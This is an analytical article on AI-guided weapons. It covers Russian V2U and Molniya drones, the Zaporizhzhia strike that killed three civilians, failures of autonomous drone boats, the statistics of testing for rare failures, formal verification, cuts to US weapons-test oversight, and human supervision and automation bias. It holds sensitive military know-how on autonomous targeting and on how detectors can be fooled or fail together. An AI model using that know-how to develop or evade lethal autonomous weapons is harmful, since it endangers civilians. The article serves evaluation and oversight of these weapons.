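Sometimes the main difference between a trial and combat is who uses the system. Viktor Sakharchuk, whose company Twist Robotics makes guidance systems, told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine first used AI-guided drones on a large scale in March 2024. By June most units had lost interest. Sakharchuk blames a company that sold cheap kits without training, which left soldiers with badly configured systems that they didn't understand. He has a commercial reason to blame a competitor, but his explanation is plausible because a maker's demonstration normally has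 an expert at the controls.

### What is known of the V2U

The V2U has been in combat since February 2025. In May 2025, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who has advised Ukraine's government, estimated that Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day. Ukrainian examiners say the V2U carries a small Nvidia computer, and CSIS reports that it runs YOLOv5, a publicly downloadable detector.

One attack in May 2025 bears on how well the V2U tells targets apart. According to Beskrestnov, seven V2Us formed a circle over the village of Velykyi Burluk, then dived at vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market. CSIS treats this as a case in which the drones left a planned mission and chose their own targets. Long War Journal is more cautious. It writes that if the targets were civilian and the drones did choose them, the software may have been unable to distinguish them from military ones, or Russia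 may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles, which Ukrainian troops often use.

A person may also have directed the attack. Ukrainian military intelligence found that an operator could fly the V2U by hand over a mobile phone network. The attack came before modems disappeared from the drones. CSIS writes that drones intercepted in June and July 2025 still had modems, and that only those intercepted in October and November had none.

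If the software mistook shoppers for soldiers, the attack was a recognition failure that a trial might have missed. If Russia trained it to attack such places, it worked as intended. If an operator chose the targets, the attack is not evidence about recognition. Later reports make it more likely that at least some attacks were deliberate. Beskrestnov told the Ukrainian outlet DOU that V2Us attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026 (reported by Gwara Media, 2026). A detector is unlikely to repeatedly confuse petrol stations with military vehicles.

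Neither side has published the share of V2Us that reach or hit a target. Beskrestnov believes Russia succeeded in training the network, and he says in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) that Russia is now applying that experience to the Molniya, a much more common drone. Russia would have little reason to copy software it considered useless, so this is evidence that the V2U has worked well enough for Russia's purposes, but it doesn't show how often the drone hits the wrong thing.

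### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

The Molniya is a cheap fixed-wing drone made largely of foam and plywood. Its earlier homing software followed an object that an operator had marked, without identifying it. On 3 July 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) reported Beskrestnov's claim that Russia was now using an autonomous version in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia.

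Three days later, one of these drones killed three people in the city. Kramer (2026) gives the fullest account in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Near the station, its software was to choose the exact point to hit, most likely a propane tank. On its approach, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The Insider names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

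Much of this account depends on Ukrainian investigators.

| Claim | Evidence | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Drones of this type carry an Nvidia computer | Photographs of the modules in two other drones that did not explode | Reporters, with confirmation from Nvidia |
| The drones had no antennas for remote control | Examination of wreckage | Ukrainian investigators |
| About six drones flew together without radio signals | Monitoring by air defence | Ukrainian officials |
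| The software could recognise propane tanks | Unencrypted code and images on the computer | Ukrainian investigators |
| The drone that killed three people selected its own aim point | Inference from the other evidence | Ukrainian investigators and drone experts |

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's report, notes that the report does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* adds that a missing antenna alone wouldn't prove that software chose the target, since the drone could have been following a programmed route. The code is therefore the most important evidence, but no outside expert is reported to have examined it. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians, though Rzeczpospolita reports her view as conditional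 on the findings being confirmed.

The Ukrainian account is probably right in outline. The hardware matches, Beskrestnov had described the weapon before the strike, and investigators had already found similar wreckage. But the account comes from one side in a war, and some details may change.

None of the reports explains why the drone hit the building. It may have had no way to detect obstacles, misjudged its height or position, or started its descent too early. The satellite images that such drones use for navigation don't normally show how tall a building is. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that developers had trained the system in virtual reality, so a sim-to-real gap is another possible cause.

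Whatever the cause, a test of target selection alone would not have revealed the problem. Such a test might show the software pictures of petrol stations and count how often it picks out the propane tank. Suppose it succeeds 95 percent of the time, but 20 of every 100 drones hit something on the way. Of the 80 that arrive, 4 choose the wrong object. That makes 24 unintended strikes, and the picture test could have predicted only 4 of them.

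The strike is also weak evidence that AI mistakes people for targets, because nothing in the reporting suggests that the software took the victims for propane tanks. People had chosen to send a drone carrying explosives to a petrol station in a city, and local officials say that Russia has deliberately aimed at pumps and gas tanks during these tests. If the drone had worked as intended, it would have hit a propane tank instead of a wall and might have killed more people.

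Ukraine has tested its own self-targeting drones in occupied Crimea. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, said they attacked fuel stores and military equipment and that no civilians died. Reports of his remarks don't include how many drones took part or where the ones that missed came down.

### Drone boats that stopped at sea

The US Navy has had trouble with autonomy software even in exercises without enemy fire or jamming. In May 2025 it tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, software from the American company Anduril. Boats rejected their inputs and stopped in the water, according to Wall Street Journal reporting reproduced in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. Crews took until nine the next morning to tow them to shore. The Navy said it handled the exercise safely, but its follow-up report included warnings from four sailors and said company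 representatives had misguided the military.

RazomUA's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems* says that the boats had entered a fail-safe mode, so stopping may have been the designers' intended response to a fault. Stopping is sensible for a single boat in open water, but in a crowded exercise the group of stationary boats became a hazard to the others. If a shared fault stopped them, the failures were correlated, and a trial with one boat would not have shown their combined effect.

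Another test off California two months later ended in a collision. The Japan Times (2025) reported that one boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software glitch, a drone boat from another manufacturer rammed it and vaulted over its deck. The report links the stall to software but doesn't explain why the second boat failed to avoid the first.

Neither incident is known to have involved a neural network. Both are better evidence of how hard it is to make autonomous vehicles work together than of distribution shift. They matter for learned weapons because an accurate detector is useless if the boat carrying it fails to respond to commands.

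Anduril acknowledged failures in tests of several products, including Lattice, and called them "an essential and unavoidable part of the development process", according to DroneXL (2025). That is a reasonable defence, since a failure in an exercise does less harm than one in battle. A company spokesperson also said that a set of incidents reported by Reuters were isolated examples among hundreds of tests. She did not give a success rate, so outsiders can't tell how rare such failures were.

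### Whether retraining closes the gap

Supporters of learned weapons reply that early failures show what to fix. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, told reporters that the Russians are looking for errors and will correct them.

CSIS describes Mushtra-E, a system from the Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt that gathers images from a unit's own aircraft, checks them, retrains the recognition network and loads the new version. One configuration is for units in the field, so they wouldn't have to wait for a central laboratory. CSIS gives no figures for how much Mushtra-E improves accuracy, and it found that Kronshtadt's claims about autonomy had often gone well beyond what the company delivered.

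The benefit of retraining depends on how often it happens. Suppose a newly trained model succeeds 80 percent of the time and loses 5 percentage points a week as the enemy and the season change. With an update every four weeks, its success rate falls from 80 to 60 percent before each update and averages 70. With weekly updates, it never falls below 75 percent and averages 77.5. This assumes every update restores the full 80 percent, which requires enough new examples of whatever went wrong.

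Those examples are hard to get from a one-way drone, especially one like the later V2U, which has no modem to send video back. According to CSIS, Ukrainian experts report a reconnaissance version of the V2U that lands by parachute. Its recordings could give its developers images of new terrain and camouflage, but they wouldn't show what a strike drone did in its last few seconds.

Developers also need to know what their drones hit. If they assume that every vehicle attacked was military, they will label any civilian truck struck by mistake as military in the next training set. The retrained detector may make the same error with more confidence.

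Retraining can also make a network worse at what it already does well, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A detector retrained on snow scenes may get worse at finding vehicles in summer unless its developers keep summer images in the training set.

Retraining probably closes much of the gap for conditions that last for weeks and produce plenty of footage, such as a new season or a new type of vehicle. The improvement against moving targets between 2025 and 2026 is consistent with this. Retraining is less likely to help against a deception the enemy has just introduced, or with failures that leave no record.

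A published comparison could show how large the gap between trial and combat performance is and how much retraining reduces it. An army would test one version of the software in a trial and record the results separately for open ground, woods, snow, moving targets and jamming. It would then use the same version in combat for several weeks, log every launch, including drones that disappeared, and adjust the trial results to the mix of conditions the drones met in combat. Any remaining difference would be the part of the gap the trial did not predict.

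To measure the effect of retraining, the army would randomly assign each drone the original or the updated version and send both groups on the same kinds of mission in the same weeks. About 80 launches with each version would usually be enough to distinguish a success rate of 80 percent from one of 60 percent. Ukraine reportedly launched about 110 Hornets a day in 2026, which would provide enough flights for this test.

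Finding out what each drone hit would be harder. Satellite images or a second drone could confirm some strikes. People who did not know which version had flown should judge the results, and they would have to count strikes on the wrong object and crashes on the way, such as the one in Zaporizhzhia, as separate outcomes. An army could publish these totals months later, once it had replaced both versions, without telling the enemy much about the software in use.

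## Can testing show that dangerous failures are rare enough?

About 80 launches per software version are enough to tell an 80 percent success rate from a 60 percent one, but detecting smaller differences takes more. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives a figure of about 356 trials per version to distinguish 70 percent from 60. Rare failures take even more launches to detect. If a drone attacks the wrong vehicle once in 1,000 launches, a test of 300 launches will probably include no such attack. At that rate, a force that launches 10,000 drones in three months, as Ukraine reportedly did with the Hornet, would attack the wrong vehicle about ten times.

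### What a flawless run proves

If a weapon fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A weapon that fails 2 percent of the time has a 13 percent chance of completing 100 trials without a failure, so a flawless run of that length is weak evidence that a weapon's failure rate is below 2 percent.

Statisticians turn this into an upper bound. They look for the failure rate at which a flawless run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening, which is

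1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 20 flawless trials the bound is 13.9 percent, and after 50 it is 5.8 percent. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) write in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that most robotics studies report success rates from 20 to 40 real trials. Some use fewer, such as *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which ran ten trials per task and calculated that even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72 percent.

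| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A buyer who accepts less confidence needs fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying policies trained by reinforcement learning, calculates that about 45 runs without a failure rule out a failure rate of 5 percent or more at 90 percent confidence.

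The test can also reject weapons that meet the requirement. A weapon that fails 0.5 percent of the time, half the permitted 1 percent, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Its makers would do better to plan a longer test that allows a few failures.

Hardware cost is not the main obstacle to testing a cheap drone. At $600 each, 2,995 drones cost about $1.8 million, and many trials can use an inert charge and leave the drone intact for reuse. The same number of million-dollar missiles would cost about $3 billion.

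A trial provides evidence about how often a dangerous failure happens only if that failure could have happened in the trial. Three hundred flights over a range where the only vehicle is a tank can show that the drone hits tanks, but they provide no evidence about how often it would attack a farm truck.

### When 300 trials are worth 44

The formula assumes that trials are independent, so the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the next. But robot trials often share a setup, an operator or a long period of continuous running, as *Physical AI* points out. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) treats every run as independent, and its operators rearranged the scene at random before each real run. That removes one shared condition, but others, such as a badly calibrated camera, would still affect every run.

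Suppose that testers fly 300 trials on ten days, 30 a day. Flights on the same day share the weather, the light and the vehicles on the range. If the results within a day have a correlation r, and each day has m flights, the number of independent trials that would give the same information is roughly

300 / (1 + (m − 1) × r).

With m = 30 and r = 0.2, this comes to 44. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 percent to about 7 percent, although the testers flew the same number of flights and saw no failures.

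| How testers spread 300 flawless flights (r = 0.2) | Effective number | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 days, 1 flight a day | 300 | 1% |
| 100 days, 3 flights a day | 214 | 1.4% |
| 10 days, 30 flights a day | 44 | About 7% |

More flights on the same ten days would hardly help, because the effective number would never exceed 50 however many were flown. Flights in new places, seasons and types of traffic would add much more, but they are slower and more expensive to arrange.

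Testers can't measure r from a flawless run, because the results don't vary. They have to take it from earlier trials that included failures, or assume a value and say so. Tests of detectors have the same problem. Thirty labelled images from each of ten videos amount to far fewer than 300 independent tests.

### Why a retrained model starts a new count

Retraining can change every weight in a network, so the new version may make mistakes that the old one never made. Suppose that an army flies 299 flawless trials, then retrains its detector on snow scenes, and the new version attacks one farm truck in 50 that the old version would have ignored. The first 299 trials could not have revealed that error because they tested the old version. If the army flies another 100 flawless trials and pools them with the first 299, it will report an upper bound of 0.75 percent on the failure rate, although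 the 100 flights that tested the new version support a bound of 3 percent.

Engineers can still use some of the old evidence. They can run both versions on images recorded during the earlier flights and concentrate new trials on cases where the outputs differ. However, if the new version steers differently early in a flight, it will soon encounter views missing from those recordings. Engineers can also retrain only the detector, so that more of the steering software's earlier test results still apply.

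Frequent retraining helps a weapon keep up with changing conditions, but it leaves less time to test each version. At 110 flights a day, roughly the reported rate for the Hornet, the 2,995 trials needed to show 99.9 percent reliability would take about 27 days. An army that retrained every week would replace each model long before its testing was finished.

The Pentagon's rule against repeating safety reviews of counter-drone systems applies only while a system's configuration and use stay the same, according to the official announcement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The rule is sensible for conventional equipment, but if officials treat a retrained network as the same configuration, they could apply the old review to software that nobody has tested.

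### How a fleet fails together

Two fleets can have the same average failure rate but very different worst days. Suppose each fleet launches 100 drones a day, and 1 percent of launches fail over the long run. In one fleet the failures are independent, while in the other a shared flaw makes every drone fail in conditions that occur on one day in 100.

| | Independent failures | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
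| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days without a failure | 37% | 99% |
| Worst day in a typical year | About 5 drones | All 100 drones |

The fleet with the shared flaw loses a whole raid three or four times a year if a failure means a missed target. If failures are instead attacks on civilian vehicles, 100 could happen before anyone understands what has gone wrong.

Ordinary trial counts don't show this difference. If the fleet flies 100 drones on each of three days without a failure, it has completed 300 flawless flights but sampled only three days. The upper bound on the share of days when everything fails is 63 percent. Showing that such days make up less than 1 percent of the total would take 299 flawless days in varied conditions.

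An enemy makes the problem worse, because the calculation treats bad conditions as chance events. If the shared flaw is that the detectors misread a certain paint pattern, an enemy who discovers this can paint every vehicle that way, and the bad conditions will then occur every day instead of one day in 100.

Using two different models or maps, each on half the fleet, limits the damage from a flaw that only one of them has. Testers can check for shared flaws by giving both models the same difficult cases and counting how often they fail together. If each fails on 5 percent of the cases and the failures are independent, both should fail on 0.25 percent. A joint rate of 3 percent would show that the second model gives much less protection than it would if the failures were independent.

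### What simulation can add

A simulator can run a million approaches without damaging a drone, and it is particularly useful for finding where a system starts to fail. *ROBOGATE* (2026) used 20,000 runs of a robot arm's task, apparently in simulation, to estimate the friction and object weight at which the arm's success rate drops to 50 percent. The range for friction was fairly narrow, from 0.45 to 0.55. The estimate for weight was much less certain, from 0.1 to 0.75 kilograms, because the effect of weight depended heavily on other conditions. Testers can use estimates like these to decide which real trials to run.

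Engineers can also make a simulator produce dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality, then weight each case by how common it really is. Researchers have used this technique for self-driving cars, but if they misjudge how common the cases are, the final failure rate will be wrong too.

Badithela and colleagues developed a way to check a simulator against reality and correct its results. They tested robots that handle objects. Their method first sets up many conditions in simulation, then picks some of them at random and repeats those with a real robot. The estimate of real performance is

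average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result in the same conditions).

Suppose a drone succeeds in 95 percent of 10,000 simulated approaches. Testers choose 100 of those approaches at random and repeat them in real flight. The drone succeeds in 88 of the real flights and 94 of the matching simulations, so the simulated success rate was 6 percentage points too high in this sample. Subtracting that from 95 percent gives a corrected estimate of 89 percent. The sample has to be random because real flights made only in good weather would correct the simulator only for good weather.

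In their experiments, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20 to 25 percent, which is useful but still leaves most of them necessary. They also describe a case in which the simulator was so unlike reality that using it brought no benefit over real trials alone.

The saving is likely to be smaller for rare failures. The dangerous cases are those in which the real drone fails but the simulated one succeeds. The Delft racing drone's simulator, for example, was poor at predicting real crashes. If 100 matched pairs of real and simulated flights include no such case, the upper bound on how often it happens is still about 3 percent. A million flawless simulations can't lower that figure without more real flights to compare them with.

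A simulator also contains only what its designers put in it. If they never modelled a puddle with a metallic sheen, no number of runs will show that the detector mistakes it for a vehicle.

### What a mathematical proof can cover

Trials check a limited number of cases. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a network's output has a certain property for every input in a stated range, even if the range contains infinitely many inputs.

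A very small network shows how this works. Let

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

Each "max" is a common building block of neural networks and passes on positive numbers but replaces negative ones with zero. We can prove that f never exceeds 1 by dividing the inputs into three cases. If x is below 0, f is 0. If x is from 0 to 1, f equals x. If x is above 1, f is x − (x − 1), or 1. These cases cover every number, so no test could find an exception.

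The best-known use of this method concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. Researchers trained 45 small networks to give similar advice in a tiny fraction of the space. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

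In 2017, Guy Katz, then at Stanford University, and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that checks such networks. One property they tested was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is almost straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Each network has 300 building blocks that can be on or off, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to examine one at a time. Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the property, ruling out large groups of combinations at once. It proved some properties, found counterexamples to others, and ran out of time on a few.

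A counterexample is useful because engineers can fix the network or add a rule to cover the gap. But a proof applies only to the network's output for given inputs. It does not show that the sensors measured the distance correctly or that following the advice prevents a collision. To prove that the advice prevents collisions, engineers must also model how both aircraft move, and the proof is only as reliable as that model.

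It is much harder to prove that a system relying on a detector will never strike an ambulance. A colour picture of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, and none of them has a fixed meaning like distance or speed. To state the property, engineers would have to define mathematically every picture that contains an ambulance, from any angle, in any light and even partly hidden by trees, and that definition would itself be a perfect ambulance detector.

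Researchers usually prove the narrower claim that the label on one picture of an ambulance stays the same if each pixel becomes brighter or darker by a small amount, such as up to 1 percent. This shows that some deliberate tampering can't change the label. But moving the camera a metre can change many of the pixels by much more, so the proof may not cover the next image in the same video. Even ten thousand such proofs would leave out nearly all pictures of ambulances.

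Verification is therefore more useful for the parts of a weapon that work with a few meaningful numbers. The Delft policy has three layers of 64 neurons, fewer neurons than an ACAS Xu network has, so a similar check of its steering commands may be feasible. Engineers can also prove that ordinary code will not release a weapon without an approval message. Neither proof would show that the object on the screen is a lawful target.

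### What has happened to official testing

In the United States, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently checks whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office. He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to deploy the best systems quickly (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025).

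*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists 89 authorised civilian positions at the testing office before the order, 30 the following month and 45 in January 2026. Press reports put the starting figure at 126. The number of programmes the testing office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended.

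In February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 fast-track programmes, which are meant to deliver weapons sooner, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Its staff worried that the services could use the fast track to avoid legally required tests. They also reported gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, which includes jamming. The order also ended the office's contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that held much of its test data. GAO found that this disrupted access to the data for about two months.

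GAO concluded that weapons with undocumented faults had become more likely to reach troops. It did not identify any such weapon, but one would be hard to find if fewer people were looking.

Outsiders can also see less since 30 July 2026, when the office closed public access to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said that enemies could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from scattered details. This is a real risk, particularly for learned weapons, because a list of conditions in which a detector fails would help an enemy hide from it. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, replied that hiding malfunctions could get service members killed. The Pentagon could partly address both concerns by publishing the number of trials and failures without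 describing what caused the failures.

The Pentagon's main AI office has had staffing problems too. Its responsible-AI division, whose work includes testing and monitoring, had only three of its ten positions filled in February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The article also reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were unfinished in April. By then the Pentagon was counting 378 uses of AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the ten project officials GAO surveyed said their teams had identified risks in operational use. That is not necessarily a bad sign, since a team that looks for risks should find some.

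Other changes could strengthen testing. Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security gave agencies until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI, and until early September to plan a dedicated test range. The range depends on funding from Congress, and the agencies may classify the methods. Common methods would make it easier to compare results from different programmes, but would not provide the staff to run the tests.

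### What waiting costs

Hegseth's main argument for faster fielding is that delay also harms people. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025.

Suppose a new guidance module would save five lives a month and a full test takes four months. Waiting for the test would lead to 20 deaths that the module could have prevented. If there is a 10 percent chance that the module has a flaw that would kill 300 people before anyone noticed, and the test would reveal it, testing saves 30 lives on average and is worth the delay. If the chance is only 5 percent, testing saves 15 on average, and the army should field the module at once. Hegseth's argument can therefore be right for some weapons, but applying it requires an estimate of how likely a serious flaw is, and an organisation that cuts its testing will have a less reliable estimate.

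Testing can also help reduce delays if it finds problems early. GAO reported in December 2025 that problems found during tests had contributed to delays in Pentagon programmes. According to MeriTalk, GAO recommended practices that leading companies use, such as involving testers early, testing in repeated small rounds and asking users for feedback.

Staged fielding is a compromise between waiting and fielding everywhere. An army could start by having a person make every decision while the software only records what it would have attacked. The army could then let the software attack in areas without civilians, and widen its use only if the record stays good. The counter-drone memo already takes a similar approach, allowing temporary or conditional approval of systems whose tests show low or manageable risk. It also requires officials to justify any refusal in writing, which gives them a reason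 to approve doubtful cases.

The size of each stage affects how many failures it could produce. After n launches without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so another n launches should produce no more than about three failures on average. An army that doubles its total at each stage could go from 300 launches to 4,800 in four stages and stay within this limit at each one, as long as no failures occur. If it went straight from 300 launches to 10,000, the expected number of failures could be as high as about 100.

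This only works if the next stage resembles the earlier ones and someone finds out what each drone hit. A record from empty fields is little help in deciding whether to use the weapon on a public road. The enemy will also study the weapon between stages. In the early stages, most of the protection comes from the person who approves each attack, so that person's ability to notice a wrong target matters as much as the number of launches.

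## Would a human supervisor catch the errors?

A person who approves each attack can correct a detector's mistakes only if they notice something the detector missed and have time to act on it. How much they see and how long they have depend largely on when they make their last decision.

### Approval, veto and control before launch

A weapon under approval control attacks only if a person agrees. A weapon under veto control attacks unless a person stops it. With pre-launch control, a person chooses the area, time and type of target but can't intervene after launch. These types of control roughly match the Pentagon's terms "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "autonomous", as Just Security explains.

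| | Approval | Veto | Pre-launch control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | The target on the weapon's camera | The same, if they are watching | Information about the area from before the flight |
| Time to decide | Until the target moves away | Until impact | Possibly hours, but none after launch |
| If the person does nothing | No attack | Attack | Attack |
| If the link fails before a decision | No attack | Attack, unless the weapon breaks off | No change |

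Governments disagree about what form of human supervision to require. Ukrainian defence ministry rules say that people must verify targets, according to Salon, while Russian officials emphasise being able to deactivate a weapon or limit its targets. If Fedorov is correct that the self-targeting drone in Crimea had no radio connection to a pilot, Ukraine has gone beyond its own rules in at least one case.

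### Ten alerts in a minute

If one person supervises several drones that together raise ten alerts a minute, that person has an average of six seconds per alert to find the marked object on the screen, decide what it is, look for civilians nearby and respond.

If the drones use the detector with 31 percent precision from the earlier example, about three of the ten alerts are for military vehicles and seven are for civilian ones. If a proper check takes 15 seconds, the supervisor can check only four alerts. We assume that these checks are always correct. Under approval, the other six alerts lapse, so on average the drones attack about one military vehicle and no civilian ones. Under a veto, the other six attacks go ahead, so the drones attack all three military vehicles and about four civilian ones.

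A shortage of soldiers makes this problem worse. A Ukrainian drone developer told Euromaidan Press that a major advantage of autonomy is that one operator could control strikes on several targets at once. But an operator who supervises more drones has less time for each one.

Software can also speed up the search for targets long before a drone takes off. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) illustrates this with a human team that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. He argues that the faster pace could greatly increase destruction even if every target is lawful, because armies have often held back partly for lack of capacity.

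### When the link fails

Suppose that a supervisor with a working link would stop 80 percent of wrong attacks, but the link works in only 30 percent of attacks. The supervisor then stops

0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24,

or 24 percent of the wrong attacks. A trial without jamming would report 80 percent. Forces buy autonomy for the other 70 percent of attacks, in which the supervisor can do nothing.

A weapon that breaks off whenever it loses the link can't attack targets in a jammed zone. Terminal guidance is a compromise, in which the operator approves the target before the drone enters the zone and the drone completes the attack alone. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators chose the targets on their screens and the drones could continue after losing the signal, according to Just Security. If a drone flies the last 500 metres alone at 20 metres a second, the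 approval is 25 seconds old at impact. The operator can't withdraw it in that time, but much less can change in 25 seconds than during a flight of several hours. When the operator's control ends at launch, most of the protection has to come from limits on where and for how long the weapon can operate.

### Do people accept a machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's good advice. In recent experiments, soldiers and cadets showed less automation bias than critics of military AI often assume.

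*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The study compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from an earlier experiment by Horowitz and Kahn (2023).

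In the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice against a guide, cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8 percent of the time when the advice was wrong, and civilians about 18 percent, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, whether it was an AI or a person.

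Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure probably overstates their distrust. Based on the total number of trials, the count appears to include people who had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer. The advice was also designed to be right only about half the time, so ignoring it was sensible.

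*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) had 81 Australian officer cadets watch video clips and decide whether to shoot a person who approached their colleagues. Some clips had labels that imitated a detector's output, either correct or wrong, and others had none. The labels had no statistically significant effect, even in a second round with darker, blurred video. That round had only 27 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The clips also lasted about 20 seconds, which gave the cadets more time than a busy supervisor would have.

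*Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a replica of a real military targeting system. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, who worked on the study, writes that participants approved fewer strikes when the information came from the machine than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. However, a lower approval rate doesn't show that people rejected the mistaken strikes, and more detailed information could also increase approval of strikes on the wrong targets.

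Participants in an experiment with simulated drone strikes deferred to an AI much more often. When it disagreed with their first identification of a target, they reversed their decision about 58 percent of the time, the Houston Herald reports. The researchers had shown them pictures of civilian victims and urged them not to kill innocent people, according to Lab Manager's *Study Shows People Place Too Much Trust in AI*. The 58 percent isn't directly comparable with the cadets' 8 percent, because it also includes disagreements in which the AI was right.

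Expertise may explain part of the difference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, while most of the nine used people with little knowledge of the task or little reason to care about it. Trained operators will probably do better than the public, but none of these experiments tested operators under fire or at the end of a long shift.

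The West Point experiment also covered only one kind of automation bias, in which people follow a wrong suggestion. People may also fail to look for something because the machine hasn't flagged it. If a detector marks a truck but not the people beside it, a supervisor who looks only at the marked box will miss them too.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system provides evidence from combat about supervised automation, though engineers wrote its rules by hand rather than having it learn them. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on the system as an army psychologist. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

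Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, killing three people. On 23 March, the software classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. Britain's defence ministry blamed both a failure of the Tornado's identification equipment and inexperienced American troops who relied heavily on technology, according to The Register (2004).

Commanders then kept the launchers on standby as a second check. On 2 April, radio interference made the system report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so one fired immediately. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The second check failed because the officer either didn't know or had forgotten what the order would do.

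The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the army had trained operators to trust the software. The system was designed for heavy missile attacks, but friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights and there were only nine engagements of enemy missiles. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare error could kill friendly aircrew. Identification equipment also worked poorly, and weak communication links left some batteries isolated. Automation bias was only part of the problem, because more sceptical operators might still have lacked the information to correct the system.

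Hawley argues that people are very poor at watching an automated system for hours and then intervening at the right moment. An army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley writes that operators also need to understand how the software reaches its decisions, which is likely to be harder with a neural network.

The automation also worked against enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success against the nine missiles, none of which caused damage. After the second shooting, the US Air Force required Patriot crews to get its permission before firing. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since a ballistic missile often arrives before crews can get permission. He still supports a high level of automation against large missile attacks, which could overwhelm human operators.

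### When the person is the one who is wrong

People also make serious identification errors without a machine's influence. In the Australian experiment, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94 percent when the approaching person held a rifle but 32 percent when they held an unusually shaped camera. The cadets usually felt sure even when they were wrong. Remote pilots, who may have to judge a small, blurred object on a delayed video feed, could make similar mistakes.

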